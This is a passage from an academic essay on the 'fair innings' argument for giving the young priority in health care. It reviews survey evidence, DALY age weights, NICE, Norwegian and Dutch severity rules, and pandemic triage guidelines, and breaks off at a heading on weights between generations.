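### How concave, and why whole lives?

Any concave g gives some priority to the young, so the proofs don't establish how much priority a health service should give. Adler and colleagues call a γ of 1 moderate and a γ of 2 higher, but Adler's later article calls 2 moderate. In the illustration with Bognar's patients, the younger patient's ten years count three times as much with a γ of 1 and nine times as much with a γ of 2.

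Adler illustrates the strength of priority with leaky transfers, in which a better-off person loses more than a worse-off person gains. Applied to years of life, a policy might take one year from someone who would otherwise live to 70 and give some extra time to someone who would otherwise die at 20. With the square root, the policy is worthwhile if the younger person gains at least six and a half months. With the logarithm, three and a half months are enough, and with a γ of 2, one month is enough. Many people who agree that the young should come first would hesitate to take a year from one person to give another a month.

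The model also assumes that g applies to whole lives. Adler and colleagues say that this has a strong ethical justification, which Adler set out in an earlier book, but they do not argue for it in their paper. Their results depend on this assumption. If we instead apply g to each year separately and add up the values, in the spirit of what McKerlie calls the simultaneous segments view, ten years in good health are worth 10 × g(1) to both the patient of 20 and the patient of 70. The preference for the young then disappears, however concave g is.

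## Surveys: what people choose when asked

The formal models don't settle how much priority the young should get, and Williams wanted the public to decide. Researchers have asked people about this for decades. Tsuchiya (1999), in *Age-related preferences and age weighting health benefits*, reviewed nine studies of the general public, six of which measured how strong people's preferences were. According to *Age as a Criterion for Setting Priorities in Health Care*, which reports on a survey of the German public, most economic and ethical studies of age weights point towards a lower weight for older people.

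A preference for the young supports the fair innings argument only if people hold it because the young have had less life, not because they have more years left or families who need them.

### Saving the young or the old

Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, interviewed about 3,000 American households by telephone, and roughly 1,300 of them answered a question about age. They had to choose between two medical programmes that cost the same, with only enough money for one. In the main version, the first programme would save 200 people from diseases that kill 20-year-olds, and the second would save some number of people from diseases that kill 60-year-olds. After each answer, the interviewer changed that number and asked again.

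The median respondent regarded saving one 20-year-old as equivalent to saving about seven 60-year-olds. Forty per cent preferred a programme that would save 200 younger people even when the alternative would save 6,000 people aged 60.

The difference in years remaining explains part of this. On the life expectancies Cropper and colleagues used, a 20-year-old has about three times as many years left as a 60-year-old, and a 40-year-old about 1.9 times as many. But when the younger group was 40 instead of 20, the median answer was again about seven. Per year of life saved, respondents counted the 20-year-old about 2.3 times as much as the 60-year-old, and the 40-year-old about 3.7 times as much. A rule that favours people who have lived least would give the 20-year-old the higher figure. The calculation is rough because the interviewers did not tell respondents the life expectancies.

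In the national survey, one 30-year-old counted as much as eleven 60-year-olds, and a curve fitted to all the answers peaked at 28. But each respondent compared only one younger age with 60, so many may have thought of the two ages simply as "young" and "old". Harris's looser rule, which ignores age until one of the patients is nearing old age, would fit that pattern, and so would concern for people who are raising children.

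Respondents to the same surveys also chose between saving lives now and saving lives later. The median respondent regarded one life saved today as equivalent to six saved in 25 years, or 45 saved in 100 years. Among respondents in the Washington area who always chose the present, 31 per cent explained that technological progress would provide the means to save people later. They expected future people to need less help, which is different from caring less about them. About one respondent in ten preferred saving fewer lives in the future to saving more today.

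### Holding the gain equal

Researchers can remove the effect of years remaining by giving every hypothetical patient the same number of extra years, as in Bognar's case. Tsuchiya and colleagues recommended this design and tried it in the UK. Their respondents broadly favoured younger people, citing both productivity and fairness.

However, respondents tended to assume that the benefit would last for the rest of the patient's life, even after reading that it would not. Suppose a treatment gives ten years to a patient of 20 or a patient of 60. A respondent who pictures both living to 80 is comparing sixty years with twenty, so the question no longer isolates the effect of age. People made this mistake less often if they had first answered a question in which the benefit did last a lifetime. Tsuchiya and colleagues therefore advise researchers to begin with the question respondents are likely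 to have in mind.

*Health priorities and public preferences* (Dolan and Tsuchiya, 2005) compared the claims of the young with those of people with the worst prospects. One hundred people ranked groups of patients who differed in the years they had lived, their past health, and the years and health they could expect without treatment. The years already lived strongly affected the rankings. This is some evidence against a pure severity rule, which ranks patients only by their present and future health. *It is the lifetime that matters* (Dolan and Tsuchiya, 2012) measured how the UK public trades off total health against equality in health, and derived weights for different groups.

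A patient's age is the number of years they have already lived, so the rankings cannot be used to separate a concern for how much life people have had from a belief that earlier years are worth more. Separating the two requires a question about patients of the same generation with different pasts.

### Oliver's test of rival rules

Oliver included such a question in the study of fifty people that provided the health weights in the first section. He published a shorter account as *A fair test of the fair innings?* (2009). Each respondent chose between two patients in five situations and wrote a reason. Oliver then compared the choices with each person's health weights and sorted the reasons into decision rules.

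In one situation, two patients of the same generation would gain equally but had different health in the past. Anyone who cares about lifetime health should choose the patient whose past health was worse, while a QALY maximiser should have no preference. Of the fifty people asked, eighteen chose the patient with less lifetime health, nineteen had no preference, and Oliver could not classify the other thirteen on this test. The sample is too small to show which view is more common, but the answers hardly suggest a consensus for compensating past illness.

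The table gives the number of respondents whose written reason fitted each rule.

| Reason | Same generation, small differences in past health and gain | Same generation, same past health | Same generation, equal gains | Different ages, some ill health | Different ages, full health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair innings | 8 | 18 | 19 | 14 | 9 |
| Most QALYs | 6 | 11 | 19 | 14 | 3 |
| Equal length of life | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 16 |
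| Most life-years | 11 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Equal access | 9 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Productivity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Other or unclear | 15 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 2 |

Fair innings was the most common reason overall, with 68 of the 250 answers, ahead of QALY maximisation with 53. This lead is weaker evidence for the fair innings rule than it looks, because Oliver counted anyone who wrote the words "fair innings" as following Williams's rule. Where the patients' past health was the same, he also included people who wanted to treat whoever would be worse off without help, which is the same choice a severity rule would give. Forty-six of the fifty respondents also changed their rule from one situation to another.

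In two of the situations, choosing the patient with less lifetime health would narrow the gap between the two lives by about five QALYs for every QALY given up, based on the median respondent's health weights. When the patients were of the same generation, 21 people chose the larger health gain and 7 chose the smaller gap. When the patients were of different ages, 15 chose the larger gain and 19 chose the smaller gap. People seem more willing to give up health to make up for a short life than for an unhealthy one, although Williams's formula treats a missing QALY the same in either case.

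Oliver concluded that no single rule should govern every decision, and that health services should deliberate case by case. Vermeulen and Krabbe (2018), in *Value judgment of health interventions from different perspectives*, cite studies of hypothetical scenarios in which people's preferences fitted the fair innings argument best, followed by proportional shortfall and then severity. The two findings are compatible, because the argument can fit preferences better than the two alternatives and still describe only a minority of answers, as it did in Oliver's study, where it described just over a quarter.

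### Two thousand Australians

A much larger recent survey, reported in *Are Health Gains to Children and Adolescents More Important Than Health Gains to Adults?* (Peasgood, De Silva Perera and colleagues, 2026), covered 2,098 Australians aged 16 and over in 2023. It focused on the young, comparing patients aged between one month and 24 years with adults aged 40 or 55. Some treatments gave two or five more years of life, while others prevented pain, distress or trouble with walking.

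The survey used the person trade-off, which asks how many patients of one age would be as important to treat as 100 of another. Someone who thinks treating 80 children is as good as treating 100 adults gives children a weight of 1.25. The survey offered half of the respondents a "no preference" option, and the main results come from that half.

For patients aged 4 to 24, the average weights were mostly between 1 and 1.3. They were about 0.1 higher when the adults were 55 instead of 40. Respondents disagreed a good deal. When the benefit was two more years of life, 45 per cent preferred the younger group, 28 per cent preferred the adults and 27 per cent would not choose between them.

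Respondents gave infants less weight than any version of priority for short lives would predict. Two or five more years counted for less for a one-month-old or a two-year-old than for an adult, and weights across all the benefits were highest for 16-year-olds. This resembles the ranking in the complete lives system. Some respondents said that very young children could benefit less because they have little awareness of themselves. Others wanted to spare parents the experience of living with a child who would soon die. This second reason applies because the survey offered so few extra years that a baby who gained two would die as a toddler. It would not justify ranking a baby low when treatment would let her grow up. When the treatment prevented pain, even the youngest children had weights of at least 1.2.

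Peasgood and colleagues think that the low weights for infants give little support to the fair innings argument, and that ideas about productivity explain part of the pattern. But their survey included nobody older than 55, so it cannot show whether people would give less to patients who have already lived seventy years.

### Different questions, different answers

The same Australians sounded much more egalitarian when asked about principles. For treatments that extend life, 55 per cent wanted equal priority regardless of age, 33 per cent would put children first and 12 per cent would put adults first. For temporary improvements in quality of life, 64 per cent wanted equal priority. They divided almost evenly between fair, unfair and unsure when asked about governments paying more for a child's treatment than for an adult's when the gain was identical.

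One question came close to a vote on Williams's rule. It concerned Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme:

- 38 per cent wanted it to treat all patients alike, whatever the benefit and however short their lives.
- 23 per cent wanted priority for patients who would benefit most.
- 19 per cent wanted to combine the size of the benefit with priority for people who will die young, which is roughly what Williams proposed.
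- 6 per cent wanted priority simply for those who will die young.

The rest were unsure or preferred some other view. Yet 79 per cent of respondents to the online survey had agreed, as a reason for their earlier choices, that children have not yet had a chance to lead a full life, so people can find a reason sensible without basing their decision on it.

More than 46 per cent of the trade-off answers conflicted with what the same person said about principles. Peasgood and colleagues doubt that carelessness explains this, since the conflicts were unrelated to education or age. One possible explanation is that people who give less priority to infants and more to teenagers can't easily express this when a question mentions only "children". Another is that people may make a trade in response to a numerical question that they would otherwise refuse. Respondents who could not express indifference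 were at least 1.8 times as likely to favour one of the groups as those who could.

Individual answers are not very precise either. If someone thinks that 100 four-year-olds matter as much as 120 fourteen-year-olds, and 100 fourteen-year-olds as much as 110 forty-year-olds, then 100 four-year-olds should matter as much as 132 forty-year-olds. In the group that could express indifference, 55 per cent came within 20 patients of the figure their other answers implied. An earlier study, *The person trade-off method and the transitivity principle*, found that very few answers passed a strict test of this kind, although the averages passed once the researchers removed people who ranked the ages inconsistently.

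The results also depend on how responses are averaged. For two extra years of life, the gap between the highest and lowest age weights, measured relative to a 40-year-old, was 0.6 using medians, 0.8 using the preferred method and 1.88 using geometric means. A health body would have to choose an averaging method before it could claim to be following the public.

Finally, many people did not accept that the gains were equal. About 65 per cent said they had considered how illness in childhood would affect a child's later health, although the question specified identical benefits. Tsuchiya and colleagues had the same difficulty with fixed extensions of life. Even a well-designed survey therefore probably overstates the weight people give to youth itself.

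### Interviews and citizens' panels

Interviews show more of people's reasoning than survey answers do. In *A qualitative study to understand public views on the relative value of health gains*, De Silva, Bailey and colleagues (2025) interviewed 41 people who thought aloud while completing the Australian survey. Most were willing to choose by age, though some adults objected. Adolescents tended to favour younger patients, while parents often stressed that adults have children to look after. Some participants came close to fair innings reasoning by working out which patient would get the largest proportional increase in life, or by trying to equalise people's opportunities over a lifetime, but this was one pattern among several.

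Canadians who discussed the issue in groups favoured the young more strongly. *Access to novel drugs and therapeutics for children and youth* (Gauvreau, Wight and colleagues, 2023) reports on four online panels held in 2021 with 45 people, who received a summary of the evidence beforehand and then talked for three hours. The panellists overwhelmingly thought children should come before adults. One said children have a right to "the same amount of time on this Earth as anybody else". Panellists also mentioned children's future potential and particularly emphasised how a child's illness affects the family.

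This is weak evidence about the public as a whole because of who was on the panels. Ten of the 45 panelists were caregivers of children with chronic and complex diseases, fourteen were aged 16 to 21, and only one was 65 or over. The panels discussed how to assess drugs for children, so nobody had to explain the policy to an older patient who would lose a treatment because of it. Still, the panels show that ordinary people find the fair innings argument persuasive when they have time to discuss it.

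In the Australian survey, by contrast, many people who wanted equal treatment mentioned fairness, and a few called the questions "ageist" or "disgusting". None of the 47 people who wrote that children deserved priority, or that the gain would be a larger share of a child's life, mentioned fairness explicitly.

### Can a majority set the weights?

Williams wanted health agencies to be guided by the people their decisions affect, and most people seem willing to have their views used this way. In the Australian survey, 87 per cent agreed to let researchers combine their answers with others' to inform health care decisions, and 2 per cent refused.

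But a majority can be prejudiced against the old, as it can be against an unpopular minority. A respondent who thinks old people are a burden and one who thinks they have had their turn will both choose the younger patient, and their answers will count the same in any weight calculated from the survey. In Oliver's simplest comparison of ages, nine of the fifty respondents cited productivity, and nine cited fair innings.

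Cropper and colleagues found that older respondents favoured the young as much as younger respondents did, since the number of 60-year-olds that respondents would exchange for a younger person was unrelated to the respondent's own age. In the Australian survey, however, 44 per cent of respondents aged 16 to 24 said children should have priority for life-extending treatment, compared with only 24 per cent of those aged 75 or over. Self-interest may have influenced the youngest respondents, who belonged to the age range that the survey compared with adults. It may also have influenced the oldest, if they feared that a rule favouring children would eventually deprive them of care. About 64 per cent of the online sample shared that fear for older people.

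A health body could set aside answers that rest on stereotypes or self-interest and keep those that rest on fairness, but it would need a view about which reasons are legitimate, and it cannot get that from counting answers. Even if everyone preferred the same policy, that would not show the policy was fair. Surveys are more useful if moral arguments establish that people who have had little life deserve some priority but leave open how much. Public opinion is then a reasonable way to choose within the range that remains.

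The range is still wide. If everyone whose life is saved reaches 80 in good health and the others die at their present age, the American median of seven 60-year-olds for one 20-year-old corresponds to an exponent of about 1.6 in Williams's formula. For the Australian survey, if patients aged 10 and 40 would die now without treatment and live two more years with it, a weight of 1.3 for the child corresponds to an exponent of only 0.2. Applied to Bognar's patients, the American exponent makes ten years for the 20-year-old count about six times as much as ten years for the 70-year-old, while the Australian exponent makes them count about 1.25 times as much.

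Some of that difference comes from the questions. The Americans were choosing between young adults and people nearing old age, with whole lives at stake, while the Australians were choosing between children and adults in mid-life, with small equal gains. In the surveys that compared young people with old people, respondents favoured the young on average. Results differ on how strong that preference is, whether babies should come first or last, and whether fairness is the reason. All of these respondents lived in rich countries, where a death at 20 is rare, and people in places where many children die before five might answer differently.

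## What health bodies and triage guidelines have done

Health bodies, unlike people who answer a survey, have to face the patients who would lose by their choices. If a health body publishes an age rule and keeps it, that is some evidence that institutions can defend the rule in public. It does not prove that the rule is fair, because an unfair rule can also survive when few people notice it.

### The age weights in the first DALYs

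The Global Burden of Disease study, which counts the world's health losses in DALYs, first appeared in the World Bank's *World Development Report* of 1993 and multiplied every lost year by an age weight. Murray (1994), in *Quantifying the burden of disease*, set out the method. The weight on a year lived at age x is:

weight = 0.1658 × x × e^(−0.04x)

The factor x makes the weight rise from zero at birth, and the exponential factor later brings it down. The weight peaks at about 1.5 at age 25 (1/0.04). Chen, Jacobsen and colleagues (2015) explain in *The evolution of the disability-adjusted life year (DALY)* that the constant 0.1658 scales the weights so that the worldwide total of DALYs is the same with and without them. The weights therefore shift the burden between ages without adding to it.

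The table gives the weight at several ages and the loss from a death at each age, on the simplifying assumption that the person would otherwise have lived to 80. The last column also discounts future years at 3 per cent, as the original study did.

| Age | Weight on a year at this age | Years lost by dying now | With age weights | With age weights and discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80 | 86 | 33 |
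| 5 | 0.68 | 75 | 84 | 36 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 70 | 80 | 37 |
| 25 | 1.52 | 55 | 59 | 32 |
| 40 | 1.34 | 40 | 37 | 23 |
| 60 | 0.90 | 20 | 14 | 11 |
| 70 | 0.71 | 10 | 6 | 5 |

The age weight is zero at birth, but it applies to each year at the age when the person would have lived it, so a baby who dies loses her twenties and thirties at their full weight. Without discounting, a newborn's death counts for more than a death at any other age. With discounting, a death at about ten counts the most, and a newborn's death counts about as much as a 25-year-old's. *What values do we need keep in mind about DALY part I*, an introduction to the measure from the charity Giving What We Can, wrongly infers from the zero weight that a newborn's death counts as no DALYs.

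The low weights in childhood matter much more for nonfatal illnesses than for fatal ones. A year of severe pain at age one has a weight of 0.16, about a tenth of the weight it has at 25.

### Dependence on people in middle life

Murray weighted years of life by age because the young and the old depend on adults. Giving What We Can adds that they depend on adults for care and emotional support as well as money, and that Murray did not claim that a young adult's life is worth more in itself. If a 30-year-old mother falls ill, her children and perhaps her parents lose support too, and the extra weight on her year accounts for their loss.

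This argument is about efficiency. It is an attempt to count all the good a healthy year does, including for other people, and someone who did not care how evenly years of life are distributed could accept it in full. Bognar found this defence of age weights unsatisfactory in 2008.

In his own case of the patients aged 20 and 70, the DALY weights and the fair innings argument both favour the younger patient, whose ten years come to 15.1 weighted years against the older patient's 6.2. But suppose patients aged 5 and 25 are both about to die, and a drug would give either of them five healthy years. The fair innings argument favours the child, who has had a fifth as much life, while the DALY weights favour the 25-year-old, by 7.6 weighted years to 4.6.

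Chen and colleagues report two common objections. One is that if social roles justify the weights, it is hard to see why only age should count. A nurse of 60 who looks after a disabled son has more people depending on her than many 25-year-olds, yet her year counts for 0.9 and theirs for 1.5. The studies deliberately ignored such differences. According to the World Health Organization page *Disability weights, discounting and age weighting of DALYs*, they excluded race, occupation and socioeconomic status, and considered only age and sex. A defender could borrow Daniels's point that everyone passes through every age, whereas few people become nurses. That makes weighting by age less unfair than weighting by occupation, but a defender who relies on it concedes that a person's value to others does not by itself justify a larger weight.

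The other objection is that counting lost years already favours the young. In the table, a death at 25 loses 5.5 times as many years as a death at 70 before any weighting, and the age weights raise that to more than nine times. Someone who would put the 25-year-old first only because she loses more years would see this as counting her youth twice. Murray could answer that the weights measure a separate loss, to her dependants. That answer is sound, but it doesn't address the objection to ranking patients by their usefulness.

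### Anand and Hanson's critique

The economists Sudhir Anand and Kara Hanson made the best-known criticism of the age weights in *Disability-Adjusted Life Years* (1997). They found the implications of both age weighting and discounting unacceptable. They also argued that the measure's supporters had confused measuring the burden of disease with allocating resources, which requires different information.

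Suppose a woman of 25 and a man of 70 both have equally severe migraine for a year. If the task is to measure how much illness there is, the two cases seem plainly equal, but the age-weighted DALY counts his as less than half as large as hers. If the task is to decide whom to treat first, it may matter that she has two small children. The cost of treatment, what each patient can afford, and how healthy each has been so far may also matter, but a count of DALYs includes none of these.

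Anand and Hanson concluded that allocating resources to minimise total DALYs would be inequitable, and the fair innings argument supports that conclusion. If the man has had migraines since childhood and the woman has never been ill before, minimising age-weighted DALYs still gives her priority over him by more than two to one, without counting the years he has already lost.

Some national studies had already left out the age weights or soon did so. *Burden of disease in Thailand* kept the 3 per cent discount rate but rejected the age weights, on the ground that children and older people should not count for less than adults. The main European studies of the early 2000s also omitted them. According to the World Health Organization page, the global study's 2001 and 2002 editions gave every age the same weight, and the 2004 update restored the original weights but also published totals without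 them.

The 2010 edition dropped both age weights and discounting. The study's leaders at the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) attribute the change to the controversy and to advice from a network of philosophers, ethicists and economists. In *The Construction of the DALY*, Anand and Reddy (2019) write that the change came, "it seems", in response to Anand and Hanson. Anand co-wrote both papers, so this is a participant's account, though it fits IHME's description of a long debate.

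The removal is good evidence that an international body could not keep defending weights that openly ranked people's years by age. It is weaker evidence against the fair innings argument, because nobody had based the weights on that argument. IHME's history does not suggest that the study's leaders considered and rejected a weight on lifetime health.

### The same long life for everyone

One part of the DALY does resemble the fair innings argument. Vermeulen and Krabbe's review of the criteria that health systems use even describes fair innings as part of the DALY approach. To count the years lost to a death, researchers must assume how long the person would otherwise have lived, and in the global studies they assume the same long life wherever the death occurs. The core principle, according to IHME, is that everyone should live a long life in full health. In its example, a man of 20 who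 dies in a car accident in South Africa in 2010 loses 66 years, the remaining life expectancy of a woman of 20 in Japan.

Chen and colleagues compare two women aged 40, one in a poor country who can expect 20 more years of life and one in a rich country who can expect 40. If analysts used each country's own life expectancy, the poor woman's death would count half as much as the rich woman's, because she faced more dangers to begin with. Under a common standard, the two deaths count equally. This fits the idea that everyone has a claim to the same span of life, but it overstates how many years a health programme can save. Anand and Reddy argue that anyone choosing between treatments in Mozambique should use Mozambique's life table, since a child saved from malaria there will still face Mozambique's other risks, not Japan's.

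The study's leaders also faced Williams's question of whether the same innings should apply to men and women. The 1990 edition assumed a life expectancy at birth of 82.5 years for women and 80 for men. The 2010 edition used 86 for both, and Anand and Reddy quote its authors as seeing "no reason that society should have lower aspirations for health for males than females". Anand and Reddy object that women live longer partly for biological reasons, so a woman who dies at 40 loses more years than a man who dies at the same age, and a common standard understates women's losses. The two sides are measuring different things, since the years lost depend on how long women and men actually live, while a claim to a normal span could well be the same for both.

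Unlike the common standard, the simpler measure of potential years of life lost includes a threshold. It fixes a target age, such as 80, and counts the years by which each death falls short of it. A death at 75 then counts as five lost years and a death at 85 as none, much as deaths after 70 count for nothing in Gould's arithmetic. Chen and colleagues point out that, under this measure, nothing a health service did for people over 80 would reduce the burden of disease. The global studies avoid this by counting the further years that people can expect to live at the age when each death occurs, so a death at 85 still counts.

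With the age weights removed, a year lost at 25 counts the same as a year lost at 70. But a death at 20 still accounts for well over three times as many lost years as a death at 70, so programmes that save young people avert more DALYs.

### Absolute and proportional shortfall

Bodies that decide which treatments to fund have avoided age weights too, but several give extra weight to severe illness. According to Vermeulen and Krabbe, severity informs reimbursement decisions in Norway, Sweden, France, Germany and Spain, among other countries. How a health body defines severity determines how young and old patients fare.

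Absolute shortfall is the number of future QALYs that patients lose to their illness under existing care. Proportional shortfall is that loss as a share of the QALYs they would have had left without the illness. Neither formula includes the patient's age.

Suppose a woman of 30 and a man of 75, both in full health until now, fall ill. Her illness cuts her remaining healthy years from 50 to ten, and his cuts his from ten to one.

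| | Woman of 30 | Man of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| QALYs left without the illness | 50 | 10 |
| QALYs left with it | 10 | 1 |
| Absolute shortfall | 40 | 9 |
| Proportional shortfall | 80% | 90% |
| Absolute shortfall, discounted at 3.5% | 15.1 | 7.4 |
| Proportional shortfall, discounted at 3.5% | 65% | 88% |

Absolute shortfall puts the woman first by a wide margin, while proportional shortfall puts the man slightly ahead. The rankings differ because she has more QALYs to lose, which increases her absolute loss but also increases the total that the proportional measure divides it by.

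NICE uses both absolute and proportional shortfall. Under the rule it introduced in 2022, the QALYs that a treatment adds count 1.2 times if the patients' absolute shortfall is at least 12 QALYs or their proportional shortfall is at least 85 per cent. They count 1.7 times if the absolute shortfall is at least 18 QALYs or the proportional shortfall is at least 95 per cent. If the two measures give different weights, the higher one applies. NICE calculates both shortfalls from QALYs discounted at its usual 3.5 per cent, comparing patients with people of the same age and sex in the general population.

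The woman receives a weight of 1.2 because of her absolute shortfall, and the man receives the same weight because of his proportional shortfall. NICE's usual range is £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. A weight of 1.2 in effect raises that range to £30,000 to £42,000, and a weight of 1.7 raises it to £42,500 to £59,500.

NICE's rule does favour the young when an illness is long-lasting but not close to fatal. Suppose a disease permanently removes 60 per cent of a patient's health without shortening life. The woman's discounted shortfall is 14.1 QALYs, which gives her treatment a weight of 1.2. The man's is 5.0 QALYs, and 60 per cent is too small a share to qualify as a proportional shortfall, so his treatment gets no extra weight. No chronic illness could take him over the absolute limit. Because of discounting, patients need about 16 years of full health ahead of them before they can lose 12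 QALYs, and nearly 30 years before they can lose 18. Patients who can expect less than about 16 years can qualify only through proportional shortfall.

That route matters most when patients are about to die. Both of Bognar's patients would lose all their remaining health, so both would qualify for the full weight of 1.7. Since they also stand to gain the same ten years, NICE's rule gives them equal priority. Plain QALY maximisation gives the same result, even though this is the case that best supports the fair innings argument.

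### Norway and the Netherlands

Norway came closer than England to adopting Williams's idea. In 2014 a government commission proposed giving priority based on how much health patients would lose over their whole lives, including past losses. Critics said this discriminated against the old. The following year, a working group replaced it with absolute shortfall, which counts only future losses. Parliament endorsed that approach in 2016.

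The working group suggested six classes of severity, with weights rising in equal steps from 1, for patients who lose fewer than four QALYs, to 3, for those who lose 20 or more. Without discounting, the woman of 30 in the example loses 40 QALYs and would have a weight of 3. The man of 75 loses nine and would have a weight of 1.8, so her QALYs would count 1.7 times as much as his. Williams's formula, with an exponent of 1, gives a ratio of 1.9, because without treatment she will live to 40 and he will live to 76.

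The change therefore did little for typical older patients, whom the critics had wanted to protect. It made more difference to people with unusual pasts. Suppose a second man of 75 has the same prognosis as the first but has been in poor health since he was ten. The commission's rule would have put him ahead of the first man, and possibly ahead of some younger patients, whereas absolute shortfall treats the two men alike. Norway responded to a complaint about ageism by removing the part of the rule that could have helped the old people with the strongest claim.

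Absolute shortfall also reverses the slightly lower weight that Williams's formula gives women, if the health body compares each patient with others of the same sex. A woman who dies at 30 then loses slightly more than a man who dies at the same age, so she has the larger claim.

The Netherlands chose proportional shortfall. The Minister of Health decides what insurance must cover, on the advice of the National Health Care Institute. Vermeulen and Krabbe list the institute's main criteria as need, effectiveness, cost-effectiveness and feasibility. In 2015 the institute linked its limits to the share of remaining health that patients lose: €20,000 per QALY for losses of 10 to 40 per cent, €50,000 for losses of 40 to 70 per cent and €80,000 for larger losses. Without discounting, the woman of 30 and the man of 75 both fall into the highest band. With the chronic disease that removes 60 per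 cent of health, both fall into the middle band.

The Dutch rule thus comes closest to ignoring age in setting the weight, but the young still have an advantage because the weight multiplies the QALYs gained, and a cure for the chronic disease would give the woman 30 and the man six. For a short illness, the rule favours the older patient. Losing one QALY takes 10 per cent of the man's remaining QALYs and 2 per cent of the woman's, so his illness just reaches the lowest band and hers does not.

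### Intensive care in the pandemic

In early 2020, more than ten patients needed each intensive care bed in some regions of Italy. Several countries then wrote rules for choosing between patients. *Systemising triage* compares thirteen national guidelines and finds that few used the fair innings argument.

When patients rank similarly on clinical grounds, the Australian and New Zealand Intensive Care Society's guideline gives priority to those "who have lived through fewer life stages". The Canadian Medical Association made a similar suggestion, and Pakistan's National Bioethics Committee set out five age ranges for comparing patients. Belgium's advisory committee and Spain's health ministry explicitly rejected the principle. The Spanish ministry cited equal human dignity.

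The Australian and New Zealand version uses life stages only to break ties between patients with similar prospects, so a patient of 75 with a clearly better chance of recovery still comes before a patient of 25. The society also favoured adults with caring responsibilities in near-ties. Murray valued middle life for the same reason, but he applied it to everyone of a certain age, whether or not they had dependants.

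Health bodies disagreed more sharply about age limits. Ireland's health department opposed excluding whole categories of patients, for example by age, because doing so can imply that some groups are more worth saving than others. The Austrian, German, Spanish and Swedish guidelines took the same position. The Swiss guideline set limits that combined age with frailty. When beds ran out, it excluded from intensive care patients over 85 who scored 6 or more on the Clinical Frailty Scale and patients over 65 who scored 7 or more. In Italy, the national bioethics committee rejected age as a criterion, while the society of intensive care doctors thought an age limit might become necessary because frail old patients would occupy beds for longer.

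The Italian doctors argued for age limits on grounds of efficiency, and other bodies used age because it predicted who would survive the infection. None of the arguments for limits was based on how much life patients had already had. If a better test of survival became available, these reasons for considering age would no longer apply, but the reason behind the life-stages rule still would.

Many of the bodies that refused age limits accepted other criteria that favour the young. The clearest example is Ireland's guideline, which opposed exclusion by age but, like the Canadian, British and Pakistani guidelines, counted how long patients would live after treatment as well as whether they survived. Suppose patients of 35 and 75 are equally likely to leave intensive care alive. The Austrian, German and Swiss guidelines aimed to maximise the number who did so, which gives neither patient an advantage.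 A body that also counts later years of life will choose the 35-year-old, even if age is not one of its criteria.

The guidelines are weaker evidence of what institutions will defend than the long argument over the DALY. Their drafters worked very quickly, with little time for consultation, and mostly gave no ethical justification for their criteria, so *Systemising triage* had to infer the underlying principles. It also covers only national documents in English, French or German, so it leaves out the local policies that US hospitals used.

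### Age in the law

The law restricts the explicit use of age more than it restricts rules that disadvantage older people indirectly. In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 permits different treatment because of age only if it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The British Medical Association argued that triage rules that indirectly disadvantaged older people would pass a test of this kind in a serious pandemic, because they aimed to save as many lives as possible with limited resources. That defence does not obviously cover a fair innings rule, which may save no more lives than a lottery. Its defenders would have to show that fairness between long and short lives is itself a legitimate aim. In the United States, the Affordable Care Act of 2010 forbids Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, from using comparative effectiveness research in a way that treats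 extending an elderly person's life as less valuable than extending a younger person's.

### Explicit weights and indirect ones

Over three decades, health bodies have mostly given up explicit age weights while keeping rules that indirectly favour the young. The burden of disease studies dropped their age weights but still count the years of life lost to each death. Norway dropped lifetime health as a criterion but kept absolute shortfall. The life-stages rule in a few pandemic guidelines is a narrow exception.

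Part of the explanation may be that an official can justify an indirect rule to a patient who loses out under it. A doctor can tell a man of 75, as a fact about the treatment, that another patient would gain more from the bed. Telling him that he has already had enough life sounds like a judgement on him. Preventive medicine fits this explanation. Vermeulen and Krabbe note that many countries place strict ethical limits on using age to decide who gets treatment, yet many prevention guidelines use age as the main criterion, as an indicator of who is likely to benefit.

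How visible an age preference is may matter as well. The DALY formula openly counted a year at 70 for less than half as much as a year at 25. Readers of NICE's severity rule have to do some arithmetic to discover that most people in their late seventies cannot meet its absolute threshold of 12 QALYs. Williams wanted health agencies to publish their equity weights so that citizens could dispute them, and by that standard an age preference hidden in a severity rule is worse than an open one of the same size.

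The indirect rules are also poor substitutes for the fair innings argument, because they are based on the future years a patient may lose or gain, while the argument is based on the patient's whole life. A woman of 75 who has been ill since she was five has a strong claim under Williams's formula. NICE, the Norwegian and Dutch rules, and a triage guideline that counts life stages would give her no extra priority for those seventy years of illness.

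## Later and longer lives: whether the fair innings moves

Health bodies mostly compare patients who are alive at the same time, but governments also trade health between generations. For example, they can spend money on hospitals, which helps people this year, or on basic research, which may mostly help people born in the next century. Those people will probably live longer than we do. If so, the fair innings argument may favor us over them for the same reason it favors the young over the old.

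### Priority between generations

Williams treated this question as one of social time preference, the relative value a society places on benefits at different dates. He argued that reducing inequality in lifetime health would make the distribution between generations fairer, and speculated that this approach could extend to other public services.

We can apply his weights to people born at different dates. Suppose, for illustration, that people now live for 70 years and a later generation will live for 90, all in full health. If g, the function that gives priority to shorter lives, is the logarithm, the value of one more year is inversely proportional to lifespan, which corresponds to an exponent of 1 in Williams's formula. The later person's extra year then counts 70/90, or 0.78, times as much as the earlier person's. With an exponent of 2, the weight falls with the square of lifespan,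 and the later person's extra year counts 0.60 times as much. A programme that adds 1,000 years to present lives would tie with one that adds about 1,290 years to later lives at an exponent of 1, or about 1,650 at an exponent of 2.

The weight depends on how long each person lives, so it does not reduce every future benefit. At an exponent of 1, an extra year for a child who would otherwise die at ten in 2120 counts seven times as much as one for a person today who will live to 70. If war or a changing climate shortened later lives to 50 years, an extra year for someone living then would count 1.4 times as much as one for that person today.

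Rising lifespans could reverse the preference for the young within a single health service. If the life table behind Williams's weights reflects today's death rates, it will understate the prospects of a boy born now, because death rates will probably be lower for most of his life. In Williams's figures for men in the two highest social classes, a newborn can expect 65.8 QALYs over his whole life, and a man of 80 can expect 73.9. If falling death rates raised the boy's total to 75, his weight would be smaller than the older man's. The man of 80 would then have priority when both could gain the same small benefit, such as a month's relief from pain. The boy would still have priority if he were about to die.

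### Why a later year might count for less

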